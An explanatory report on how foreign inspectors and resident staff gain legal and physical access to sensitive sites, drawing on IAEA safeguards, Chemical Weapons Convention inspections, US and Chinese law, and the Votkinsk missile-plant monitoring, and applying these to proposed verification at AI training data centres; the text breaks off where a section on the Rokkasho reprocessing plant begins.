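# Foreign inspection and resident staff at sensitive research sites and AI training sites

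## What do foreign inspection and resident access mean?

From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union and later Russia, under a treaty between the two governments. France helped China build a high-security virus laboratory in Wuhan. About fifty posts there were intended for French researchers, but *The strange saga of how France helped build Wuhan's top-security virus lab* (Laske and Massey, 2020) found that no French researcher held any of them.

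Foreigners can enter a sensitive site only with the consent of the host state, meaning the state where the site is located. The host can consent to each visit separately, or it can give visitors guaranteed access by committing in advance to admit people it may later prefer to keep out. Governments have bargained over such commitments for missile plants, chemical works, nuclear facilities and laboratories, and researchers now propose them for the data centres where companies train the most capable AI models. A promise of entry is different from actual entry, and both are different from what visitors can establish once they are on site. For example, the Americans at Votkinsk had a right to stay and did stay, but the treaty did not allow them to enter the plant itself, as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* records.

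### Forms of access

The lightest form of foreign access is a visit by invitation. The host picks the date, the guests and the route, and has no obligation to accept the next request. After a laboratory infection with the SARS virus in September 2003, Singapore invited the World Health Organization to investigate, and an eleven-member team came. Such a team may see a great deal if the host wants it to, but it has no right to demand access.

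Routine inspection rests on a standing agreement. The best-known inspectorate of this kind is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna whose statute took effect in 1957. Its safeguards are checks that states do not use their nuclear programmes to make weapons. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that almost all states without nuclear weapons have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges them never to build any and to accept the agency's verification. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the plant's records with the declaration, verify the stock, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience,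 shared responsibility* (2026). The early system concentrated on sites that states had declared, and Baker notes that it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A later supplement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider rights to look for what a state left out.

In a routine inspection, the IAEA chooses the day, within limits that the state accepted when it signed its safeguards agreement. The IAEA may make some routine inspections unannounced, and under the Additional Protocol an inspector who is already at a site can ask to see any place on it with as little as two hours' notice. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) therefore somewhat understates how unexpected inspections can be when it argues that they are hardly a surprise, quoting the model agreement's notice periods of at least 24 hours in some cases and a week in others. Routine inspectors go only to "strategic points", the places through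 which nuclear material should flow. Host-state officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them.

A government can request a challenge inspection when it suspects another government of a violation. The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article lets any member state request an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The host must permit the inspection unless the treaty's Executive Council stops it within 12 hours. To do so, three quarters of all the Council's members must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

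Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the annex that contains the procedure, the host learns the location of the site at least 12 hours before the inspection team reaches the country. The host and the inspectors may then negotiate over where the site's perimeter runs, and the host has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival to let it inside. Five days can therefore pass between the warning and entry, although the host must log the vehicles that leave in the meantime. Inside, the team works under managed access, which lets the host cover, remove or withhold anything unrelated to the inspection. Staff may shroud equipment, remove papers and log off computers, but the host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to any violation. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's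 first 25 years.

Continuous monitoring makes advance notice irrelevant, because the host consents once, when the cameras, seals or sensors are installed. The devices record only what passes in front of them. According to Xinhua, the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025 and verified more than 24,000 seals. The equipment's value depends on an unbroken record. Georgia Tech points out that once somebody breaks a seal or removes a camera, inspectors lose confidence about what is happening at the facility and cannot simply resume where they left off.

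Resident staff are foreign inspectors or scientists who stay at a site for months or years. The host agrees to the posts in advance but can keep some control over who fills them through visas. At Votkinsk, up to thirty Americans had the right to watch the gates at any hour and patrol the perimeter. This was a form of portal monitoring, the continuous checking of everything that leaves a plant through its gates. Resident access is the most intrusive form of access because the host has to live with it every day, but it is not necessarily the most informative. A challenge team allowed inside the perimeter for a short visit may see more of a building's interior than a resident who spends a decade outside it.

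### Inspectors, scientists and the people who send them

Inspectors visit a site to check a claim. The claim determines where they may go, which instruments they may bring and what they may write down. A challenge inspection team, for instance, must not seek or record information that is clearly unrelated to the suspected breach. The inspection ends with a report that governments can act on.

A resident scientist comes to share the work. Someone who spends two years at the next bench learns, without asking, which materials the laboratory holds, how careful the staff are, which rooms stay locked and who visits. An inspector on a three-day visit cannot get to know the laboratory that well. But the scientist learns these things only as a by-product of the work, usually has no right to open a particular freezer and no duty to report on colleagues, and depends on the host for a project. A host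 has to break or leave an agreement to remove an inspector, but it can end a foreign scientist's stay by letting a joint project lapse. An empty post may mean that the host refused someone, or that nobody had work to do there.

Inspectors may work for the governments that signed a treaty or for an international institution. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time, roughly ten times the bilateral rate. The three argue that two states can manage to inspect each other but nobody can coordinate hundreds of such pairings, and that an accused state has more trouble dismissing a neutral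 secretariat's findings as political. Their figures don't measure which kind of inspector did the better job.

The choice between the other party's inspectors and international staff affects who learns the host's secrets. An inspector sent by the other party reports to a rival government, and the host has to assume that government's intelligence service will hear about anything useful. In 1988, the American teams assigned to receive Soviet missile inspectors included counterintelligence officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, no national of the accusing or accused state may serve on a challenge inspection team. The accusing state may send one observer if the host agrees, and the final report records any refusal. International staff reduce the worry about espionage but don't remove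 it, because an inspector on leave from a national laboratory will eventually return there.

### Dual-use sites

Equipment or knowledge is dual-use when it serves both civilian and military ends. A high-containment laboratory is a standard example. Its researchers work in protective suits on pathogens that often kill, spread easily and have no treatment. A weapons programme would need the same sealed rooms, stored strains and trained staff as vaccine research. According to Laske and Massey, French worries about Wuhan included the possibility that China would copy the laboratory and put it under army control.

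This difficulty is greater at AI data centres. A chemical inspector can look for sarin, which has no civilian use. But a cluster of AI chips, the processors built for training and running AI models, can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that the inspector must therefore judge whether a capability is dangerous, rather than whether a substance is present. A virus laboratory falls between the two, because an inspector can test a freezer for a particular strain but can't tell from the test why it is there. In a data centre, an inspector can't do even the equivalent of that test, because the chips look the same whatever they compute.

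### An AI training site and its secrets

An AI training site is a data centre whose linked AI chips train a large model. The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets about the height of a wardrobe. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's Fairwater data centres, where each rack holds 72 chips that share memory, and hundreds of thousands of chips work together at one site. The building has two storeys so that the racks can sit closer together and signals between them arrive sooner. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, each rack draws about 140 kilowatts and is cooled by liquid. At 72 chips a rack, 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks and draw nearly 200 megawatts, not counting the cooling plant.

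Cables join the racks into groups called pods and connect the pods across the building, so that tens of thousands of chips can work as a single supercomputer, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*. Separate lines lead out of the building. Some carry instructions from engineers who work elsewhere, and some may lead to other data centres. Microsoft has connected its Atlanta site to the one in Wisconsin and to older clusters, so a visitor to either site may see only part of the supercomputer.

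Nobody can hide an AI training site's power supply. Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and more land than 450 football pitches. The research group also finds data centres in satellite images, using rows of cooling units and backup generators to help tell them apart from warehouses. On-site technicians replace failed parts and maintain the cooling. They often work for a different company from the researchers who design the model, and those researchers rarely need to be in the building.

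The companies most want to protect information stored on their computers. This includes the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The computers also hold training data and the code and settings used in training. Where the operator rents out chips, the same kind of equipment runs work belonging to customers, who may never have agreed to an inspection. A person walking between the racks sees none of this unless someone has left a screen on or a document out.

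Someone on the floor can still learn the number and make of the chips, the layout of the network, the cooling design and the guards' routines. Some of this reveals a little about method, because the wiring and the number of chips limit how large a model the operator can train and how fast. A competitor would find that useful, but it is much less than having the model itself.

A more serious reason for hosts to keep visitors away from the racks is that someone close enough to count chips may be close enough to attach a device to one. Baker expects chip users to oppose verification for fear of exposing data and software to spies and saboteurs, and thinks some would remain uneasy about inspectors' physical proximity even if the inspection methods protected privacy. He answers that states accepted comparable risks in nuclear arms control. The comparison is fair for site locations, which the United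 States and the Soviet Union disclosed even for nuclear weapon bases. It is weaker for model weights, because a spy could leave with a working copy of the weights but not of a missile.

Inspectors also can't check for model weights at a site's gates the way they checked for missiles at a missile plant. A missile stage leaves in a rail car of known length, whereas a model can leave through a cable or on storage drives in somebody's bag, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's exit rules don't allow inspectors to search people leaving a site. Proposals for AI inspections therefore cover more than the data centre. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that data-centre inspectors assess the size of a site and check its hardware, while other inspectors go to the AI developer to interview staff, audit documents and training records, and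 perhaps review code. They think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run, even from inside the data centre.

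## Can a state legally guarantee foreign access to a sensitive site?

A state can legally guarantee foreign access by consenting to it, even years in advance. Under international law, that consent binds later governments even if they regret it. But most treaties allow a party to withdraw on a few months' notice, and many include some form of national security exemption. Domestic law can also give a building's owner or a judge a say in who enters.

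### Consent in advance

Germany lost a case in 1923 after making an argument similar to one that opponents of inspection sometimes use, that guaranteed access is impossible in principle because a sovereign state can't sign away control of its own territory.

The case concerned the Kiel Canal, which runs through Germany between the North Sea and the Baltic. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep it open to ships of every nation at peace with Germany. In March 1921, the English steamship *Wimbledon* arrived with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia and forbidden the transit of arms to either side, so the canal's director turned the ship away. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued.

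Germany argued that it could not give up its rights as a neutral in advance, because they were an essential part of its sovereignty. The Permanent Court of International Justice, in *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), rejected this by nine judges to three. It accepted that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". Germany had used its sovereignty when it signed, and its own neutrality order could not override the treaty.

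One of the three dissenters, the German judge Schücking (1923), compared the right of passage to a servitude, the legal term for a burden on land such as a neighbour's right of way. According to him, writers on international law held that such a right should limit the territorial state's sovereignty as little as possible. The majority agreed that a doubtful clause should be read in favour of the state bearing the burden, but it would not use that rule to override plain words. An access agreement should therefore specify the buildings, hours and records, because a host could interpret "appropriate access" so narrowly that it allowed almost nothing, without clearly breaking the agreement.

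The precedent is limited because the victors of a war imposed the Treaty of Versailles on Germany, and a ship's crew learns little about a country by passing through its canal. The judgment therefore gives no reason to expect that a state will volunteer to admit a rival to a laboratory. But its reasoning doesn't depend on what the territory contains, and governments have since signed access agreements covering missile plants. Sovereignty lets a state refuse such an agreement but doesn't void one it has signed.

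### How firmly a promise binds

The *Wimbledon* case also shows how little a court can do about a refusal. The judges awarded 140,749 francs plus interest, mainly for eleven days of waiting, two days of detour and some extra fuel. They ruled almost 29 months after the canal director refused the ship passage, by which time it had long since reached Danzig through the Danish straits. Money that makes up for a late cargo can't replace evidence that a host might remove while inspectors wait outside.

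Even that remedy depended on a clause in the Treaty of Versailles that let any interested power sue. The United States and China don't accept the general jurisdiction of today's International Court of Justice, so an agreement between them would need a similar clause before a court could hear a complaint. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states can suspend an offender's rights, recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations, where the United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council.

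A host can also withdraw from the agreement. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can do so on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and no outside body has to agree. The notice period is three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was six months under the treaty that put Americans at Votkinsk. The host's duties continue until the period ends, so inspectors can still demand entry after the host announces its withdrawal. Ninety days is ample for short-notice inspections, but it means that a host can guarantee resident staff their posts only a few months ahead, whatever term the agreement gives.

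Governments and laboratories make promises of access in several legal forms, which bind different parties.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who can end it | What the visitors can do about a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Both states, including their later governments | Either state, under the exit clause | Their government can complain, or sue if the treaty provides a court |
| US executive agreement, made without the Senate's two-thirds vote | Both states, as a treaty does | Either state; on the American side, usually the President alone | The same as under a treaty |
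| Memorandum between institutes | At most the two institutes | Either institute; the host state can also block visits through visas | Usually nothing, beyond ending their own cooperation |
| Contract | The parties that signed it | The parties, on its terms; one party can also break it and pay damages | Sue or go to arbitration, usually for money |

A document's title doesn't determine whether it binds a government. The United States and the Soviet Union listed their missile sites in a "memorandum of understanding", but they made it an integral part of their 1987 treaty, so it bound both governments. Technical annexes can be equally binding. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis* confirms that the convention's annexes have the same legal force as its articles. By contrast, a memorandum between two laboratories can't oblige a foreign ministry to issue a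 visa.

The President can bind the United States internationally through an executive agreement, but the agreement can't override the Constitution and, if made without Congress, generally can't displace a federal statute. A President could therefore promise access to a government laboratory fairly easily, but would need a company's cooperation or a law to promise access to its building.

### Challenge inspections and the US Constitution

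The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best test of how such a promise works in American law, because it allows challenge inspections at any private site in the country. The host has 108 hours to grant access. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours, and the two sides can then negotiate the perimeter for up to 72 hours. If they don't agree, the host's proposed perimeter stands, but it must enclose everything in the original request, and the host must still grant access inside it. The inspection can last up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

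The host has much less time at most declared sites, meaning those it has already reported. It must bring the team to the site within 24 hours, and the briefing before entry can take no more than three hours. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, the American government would have about 39 hours to get permission to enter a declared chemical plant, compared with 120 hours for an undeclared building.

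The US government needs permission to search a private site because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace-safety inspectors could not search a company without a warrant or its equivalent, even though Congress had authorised them to do so. The burden on the government is fairly light, because an inspection warrant requires less justification than a warrant to search for criminal evidence (Landynski 1986, *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.*).

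Congress applied the lighter standard to routine chemical inspections and the heavier one to challenge inspections. Under the 1998 act that implements the convention, codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the government first asks the owner or operator for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government swears that the plant is covered and that the inspectorate chose it under the agreed procedures. The act also caps visits, at one a year for many plants. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that somebody has violated the act or is doing so. Once a judge has authorised entry, anyone who wilfully obstructs the inspectors breaks the law.

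A state that requests a challenge inspection must set out its concern and the information behind it, but a concern is a lower standard than probable cause. The accusing government may also be relying on an informant or an intercepted message that it won't disclose to an American judge. If the judge refuses the warrant and the owner refuses consent, the inspectors cannot enter.

The convention's negotiators foresaw this, so a host must allow as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it limits access, it must still try to resolve the suspicion by other means, and it may not use the exception to hide a violation. An American refusal for lack of a warrant could therefore comply with the convention, and other governments accepted this limit when they joined.

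The 1998 act's national security exception is harder to defend. It allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security. The convention's managed access rules let a host protect security by limiting what inspectors see, but not by cancelling their visit. A President who used the exception to keep a team out would be acting lawfully under American law but, on the plain reading of the treaty, breaking it. The United States couldn't use the act as a defence, because under the *Wimbledon* judgment a state can't rely on its own domestic order to escape a treaty. American courts would still apply the act, because it is a later federal law than the treaty.

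The act also prohibits sending samples taken in the United States to a foreign laboratory for analysis. It lets the President object to an individual inspector, for example as a risk to national security or the country's "economic well-being", and the U.S. Code bars any court from reviewing the objection.

The United States' Additional Protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009, excludes access to activities "with direct national security significance to the United States" and to places and information associated with them. American officials decide what the exclusion covers. The United States had no duty to accept the protocol, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it to have nuclear weapons. Refusing access under this exclusion doesn't violate the protocol, but the IAEA can't draw any conclusion about places it had no right to enter.

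Nobody has tested the chemical arrangements in practice. Member states had not requested any challenge inspections by July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. No American judge has therefore had to weigh a foreign government's suspicion against the Fourth Amendment. The OPCW's staff can't create a test case because they can't open an investigation on their own initiative, as the Director-General reminded governments in a statement (OPCW, 2025).

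States with serious suspicions have used means other than a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organisation, who asked why the United States did not request an inspection if it knew enough about Syria's chemical facilities to strike them with missiles in 2018. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that in March 2026 France and other states chose a milder procedure in the same article of the convention, a formal request for clarification. The OPCW has sent teams to Syria, Ukraine, Iraq and elsewhere under other arrangements, including to Britain and Germany at their own request.

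Many member states have not completed the paperwork for a challenge inspection. They must give inspectors visas valid for at least two years, so that a team can leave at once. A team has the right to arrive on 12 hours' notice, but waiting for visas could delay it by days. The OPCW reported that by the end of May 2025, 144 of the 193 members had issued or promised such visas or required none. Another 29 had issued shorter ones, and 20 had answered incompletely or not at all. Fifty-one had not designated an airport or other point of entry for inspectors.

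### Chinese secrecy and data law

In China, the main legal obstacle is the state's control of information. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers economic development, science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Officials classify material in three grades, and the secrecy authorities settle disputes over whether something is secret. State bodies and other organisations that hold secrets may share them with foreigners only under the state's rules. The revision also requires protection for "work secrets", which are official information that is not a state secret but could do some harm if it leaked.

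These categories are wide enough to cover much of what an inspector would ask for at an AI training site that does government work. Officials could also classify a record after China had promised access to it. A careful agreement would therefore list the records and rooms that must stay open to inspectors even if they are classified.

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, adds a second restriction. Nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. A company that does so can be fined up to five million yuan and, in serious cases, lose its business licence. The rule covers only judicial and law-enforcement bodies, though commentators sometimes describe it as a ban on giving data to any foreign authority. It would probably apply to an American export-enforcement officer but might not apply to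 an inspector from an international treaty body. Even so, separate provisions restrict the export of "important" data and impose stricter controls on "core" data, which bears on national security or the foundations of the economy.

Neither law makes guaranteed access impossible, because both require the state's approval, which it can give in advance. The Data Security Law directs the authorities to handle foreign requests under China's treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can ratify a treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese law. However, China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 forbids implementing treaties in ways that harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests. Officials who wanted to stop an inspection could rely on that clause much as an American President could rely on the chemical act's exception. In both countries, a foreign government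 denied access would have a complaint under international law but little chance of success in the host's courts.

### A privately owned AI training site

If the United States promised by treaty to admit foreign inspectors to AI training sites, the government's consent would be enough under international law, but several companies may share control of a site. At Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle runs the computing equipment and OpenAI uses it. Under American law, a landlord generally can't consent to a search of premises it has leased to someone else. Crusoe might be able to admit inspectors to the grounds and Oracle to the machine halls, but inspectors would need OpenAI's consent to see training records.

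The companies could all agree to inspections voluntarily, and leases and cloud contracts could require every tenant to accept them. This would be the quickest route, but a company could withdraw its consent or break the contract and pay damages. To guarantee access, Congress would have to pass a law that required operators to report their sites, authorised foreign inspectors to enter and punished obstruction.

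Congress could copy the chemical act's warrant system. That would suit occasional visits, but it fits resident staff badly, because each warrant must state when the inspection starts and ends. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft US-China agreement that would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to AI chips. The agreement would also ban concentrations of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the ban would affect universities and modest-sized companies as well as the largest laboratories.

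A law for resident staff would probably have to rely on the exception for closely regulated industries, which officials may inspect without a warrant. In Donovan v. Dewey (1981), a case about a stone quarry, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exception ultimately depends on how pervasive and regular federal regulation is, rather than how long it has existed. A young industry could therefore qualify. But in City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Court said it had recognized only four such industries, and it refused to add hotels. To bring AI training sites within the exception, Congress would have to do more than call them closely regulated. It would first have to create something like federal mine regulation, with detailed standards and regular inspections, and the law would likely still be challenged in court.

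Trade secret claims are more likely to cost the government money than to block entry. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. It also held that a company had no claim if it handed over data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A company that built a site after an inspection law took effect would therefore have a weaker case than one whose site already existed. Monitoring devices bolted to a company's racks might also count as a taking, because in Loretto v. Teleprompter (1982) the Court treated a cable company's small permanent fixtures on an apartment building as one. The government could reduce that risk by making access a condition of a licence to run the site.

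Customers' data is a stronger barrier, but only to some inspections. Inspectors can count chips or measure power without reading anyone's files, but examining a cloud provider's storage might expose customers' content. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers from handing over that content without legal process. Congress could change that rule for inspections, or a treaty could keep inspectors away from customers' content. The chemical act would be a risky model for such limits, because it excludes "research data" from inspection unless the convention requires it. A developer's training logs are research data, so a law copied from the act would shield the records inspectors most needed unless the treaty named them.

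Export controls would also need an exception. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so without one a host might need a licence to explain its own equipment to an inspector.

In China, a private operator's consent would matter less. Once the state had approved an inspection, a company would have little practical ability to refuse it. Without that approval, the company could face punishment for cooperating.

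Military work could defeat the guarantee in either country. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and advises keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Separation also helps legally, because if a company trains a commercial model and runs a defence contract in the same hall, the government has a plausible security reason to refuse entry to the whole hall. An agreement that required defence work to run in separate, listed buildings would make that excuse much weaker at the commercial site.

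## How have foreign inspectors worked inside weapons plants?

Foreign inspectors have rarely been free to walk around weapons plants. At the sites with the longest inspection records, they worked at a gate, beside a pipe or in a small laboratory and checked one claim, sometimes for years.

### Why Votkinsk needed a permanent watch

In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant assembled one of these missiles, the Soviet SS-20. It also assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not limit and that the Soviet Union intended to keep making.

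The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart once they were packed. Their first stages looked alike, and they left the plant in canisters of similar size and weight, on similar rail cars, according to the official American history of the inspections, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Inside the canisters, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long, 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's. The Americans worried that the Soviets might ship an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. Occasional visits couldn't rule that out, because the Soviets could wait until the inspectors had left.

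The INF Treaty let each side make a permitted missile with one stage, but not two, that resembled a stage of a banned missile (Reagan Library, 1987). In return, the other side could monitor the gates of the assembly plant continuously for 13 years. Both sides would lose this right early if, after the second year, neither assembled such a missile for 12 consecutive months.

The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, so the Soviet Union had no equivalent plant to monitor. For reciprocity, the United States accepted Soviet inspectors at Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987.

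### Life at the gate

The first 24 Americans began work at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* records that a Soviet team of 22 reached Utah the same day but waited until 5 July to start, out of respect for the American national holiday. Each side was limited to thirty residents. By mid-September, 23 of the Americans worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, including engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs.

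The treaty's inspection protocol gave the host some control over who came. Each side proposed a list of up to 200 resident inspectors, and the other could strike off any name within 20 days. The host could also have an inspector removed for breaking the rules. But once it had accepted an inspector, it had to issue a visa within 30 days. Inspectors had diplomatic immunity, and the host could not enter their living quarters or read their papers.

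The American compound covered about two and a half acres, roughly 50 yards from the plant's main exit. A duty officer and three inspectors watched the portal on each shift, and pairs of inspectors walked the 4.7-kilometre perimeter. In a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, wrote that everyone worked 12-hour shifts in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment. They had to apply 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, and Soviet officials refused about half the requests.

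The Soviet inspectors had more comfortable quarters. They chose to live in a purpose-built apartment complex with a swimming pool and tennis court. The complex cost the Soviet Union $1.6 million, because each side paid for its own residents. The inspectors gave talks to local clubs and attended sports events, but always with an escort, and they could not visit private homes.

### What the inspectors could measure and open

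The protocol required everything large to pass through one main portal. The plant could have no more than two other exits, each fitted with sensors, and aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency.

The host had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile before the shipment reached the portal. Inspectors could weigh and measure every departing vehicle, but they had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold such a missile. If the host said a large vehicle carried something other than a missile, it had to show that nothing inside could be one. If the vehicle carried a missile, inspectors could measure the canister and make an image of its contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside, but the missile had to stay in place.

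Eight openings a year would deter a large fraud better than a small one. If 40 missiles left the plant in a year and the inspectors chose eight at random, they would have a 20 per cent chance of finding a banned missile if there was only one, and about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one if there were five. The Americans therefore wanted an image of every missile.

At the end of each month, the team leader gave the host a report in English and Russian that listed the missile shipments and any measurements. A member of the host's escort signed it too, and the host could add written comments. Disagreements could go to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that met in Geneva.

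The inspectors at Magna did the same job with simpler tools. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the 185-acre plant each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check for anything as large as the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The Americans at Votkinsk installed infrared profilers, television cameras and computers. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors* called the contrast in equipment striking.

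### The X-ray dispute of 1990

The most important American instrument was CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a rail car, which would measure the missile's second stage inside its canister. It wasn't ready after the first year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials had not approved its technical documents, Soviet engineers had not finished its buildings, and the Americans still had to deliver and test the equipment. The two governments agreed on detailed procedures in December 1989, and the Americans installed the X-ray source the next month.

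In February 1990, the Americans declared the X-ray machine ready, but the Soviet side disagreed. Soviet officials objected to storing images on magnetic tape, to the joint operating procedures and to the radiation safety rules. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, writes in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviet side also feared that the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and that the images might reveal details of its design.

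On 1 March, a missile car came out of the plant. The inspectors measured it and asked for a scan, but the Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to move the car into a building in the American compound, where they watched it together for eight days. A newspaper column claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the Americans. Lifflander denies this and recalls the guards putting their rifles on the floor while the two sides threw a foam football around.

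On 9 March, the Americans asked for the canister to be opened. They shone torches inside and saw three stages, which indicated an SS-25. The Soviet side then took the missile car away without a scan, and two more left that day after only manual checks. The Americans had good evidence about the first missile because the treaty gave them another way to check it, but much weaker evidence about the other two.

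The American site commander declared that his government had been denied its rights, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Baker's protest was believed to be the highest-level complaint about the treaty so far. According to Lifflander, however, the United States classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which made it easier to settle. Officials from Washington and Moscow spent five days at the plant and changed the procedures without reducing what the machine could measure. The machine was scanning missiles by the end of the month.

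Even with CargoScan working, the Americans couldn't see inside the plant, and they knew nothing about factories elsewhere. The treaty partly filled this gap with satellites. For up to three years, each side could ask the other, up to six times a year, to open the shelter roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles within six hours so that satellites could see what was there. But the monitoring at Votkinsk could still miss a different kind of weapon. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials later attributed the missile to a design bureau in Yekaterinburg, so inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would probably have seen nothing of it.

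### How the watch at Votkinsk ended

The INF monitoring rights expired on 31 May 2001, and inspections under that treaty stopped at both plants. But the Americans stayed at Votkinsk under a second treaty, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range weapons. Baker notes that the two governments accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range weapons, where the stakes were higher.

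The START rules did not allow X-ray images. Inspectors measured and looked at each canister and recorded each missile's unique identifier, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. The identifiers recorded at the gate also helped inspectors check other sites. *“Bulava” Was Left Unsupervised* (2009), a Russian article published in translation by Watching America, describes how the Americans could note a new missile's number at Votkinsk and, within a day, announce an inspection of the military unit that was supposed to have it.

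START also gave Russia the right to monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah, that assembled the Peacekeeper missile. That right ended in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the missile. From June, up to thirty Americans were at Votkinsk, while no Russians were monitoring an American plant. The treaty's rules were the same for both countries, but only Russia was still making missiles that qualified for monitoring. The Russian article criticizes the United States for having asked Russia's inspectors to leave.

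The last Americans left Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) reported that Russia was insisting that the next treaty exclude plant monitoring. Some Republicans in Congress told The Washington Times (2009) that nothing could replace a daily presence. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association replied that how much was lost depended on what other checks the two sides agreed on. New START, the treaty that followed, required only a notification within 48 hours when a missile left a factory, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

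### Inspectors inside a plutonium plant at Rokkasho

Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a bomb. The IAEA checks that the operator has not diverted any. The plutonium moves through the plant as a liquid, unlike a missile, which leaves its factory as a single large object.

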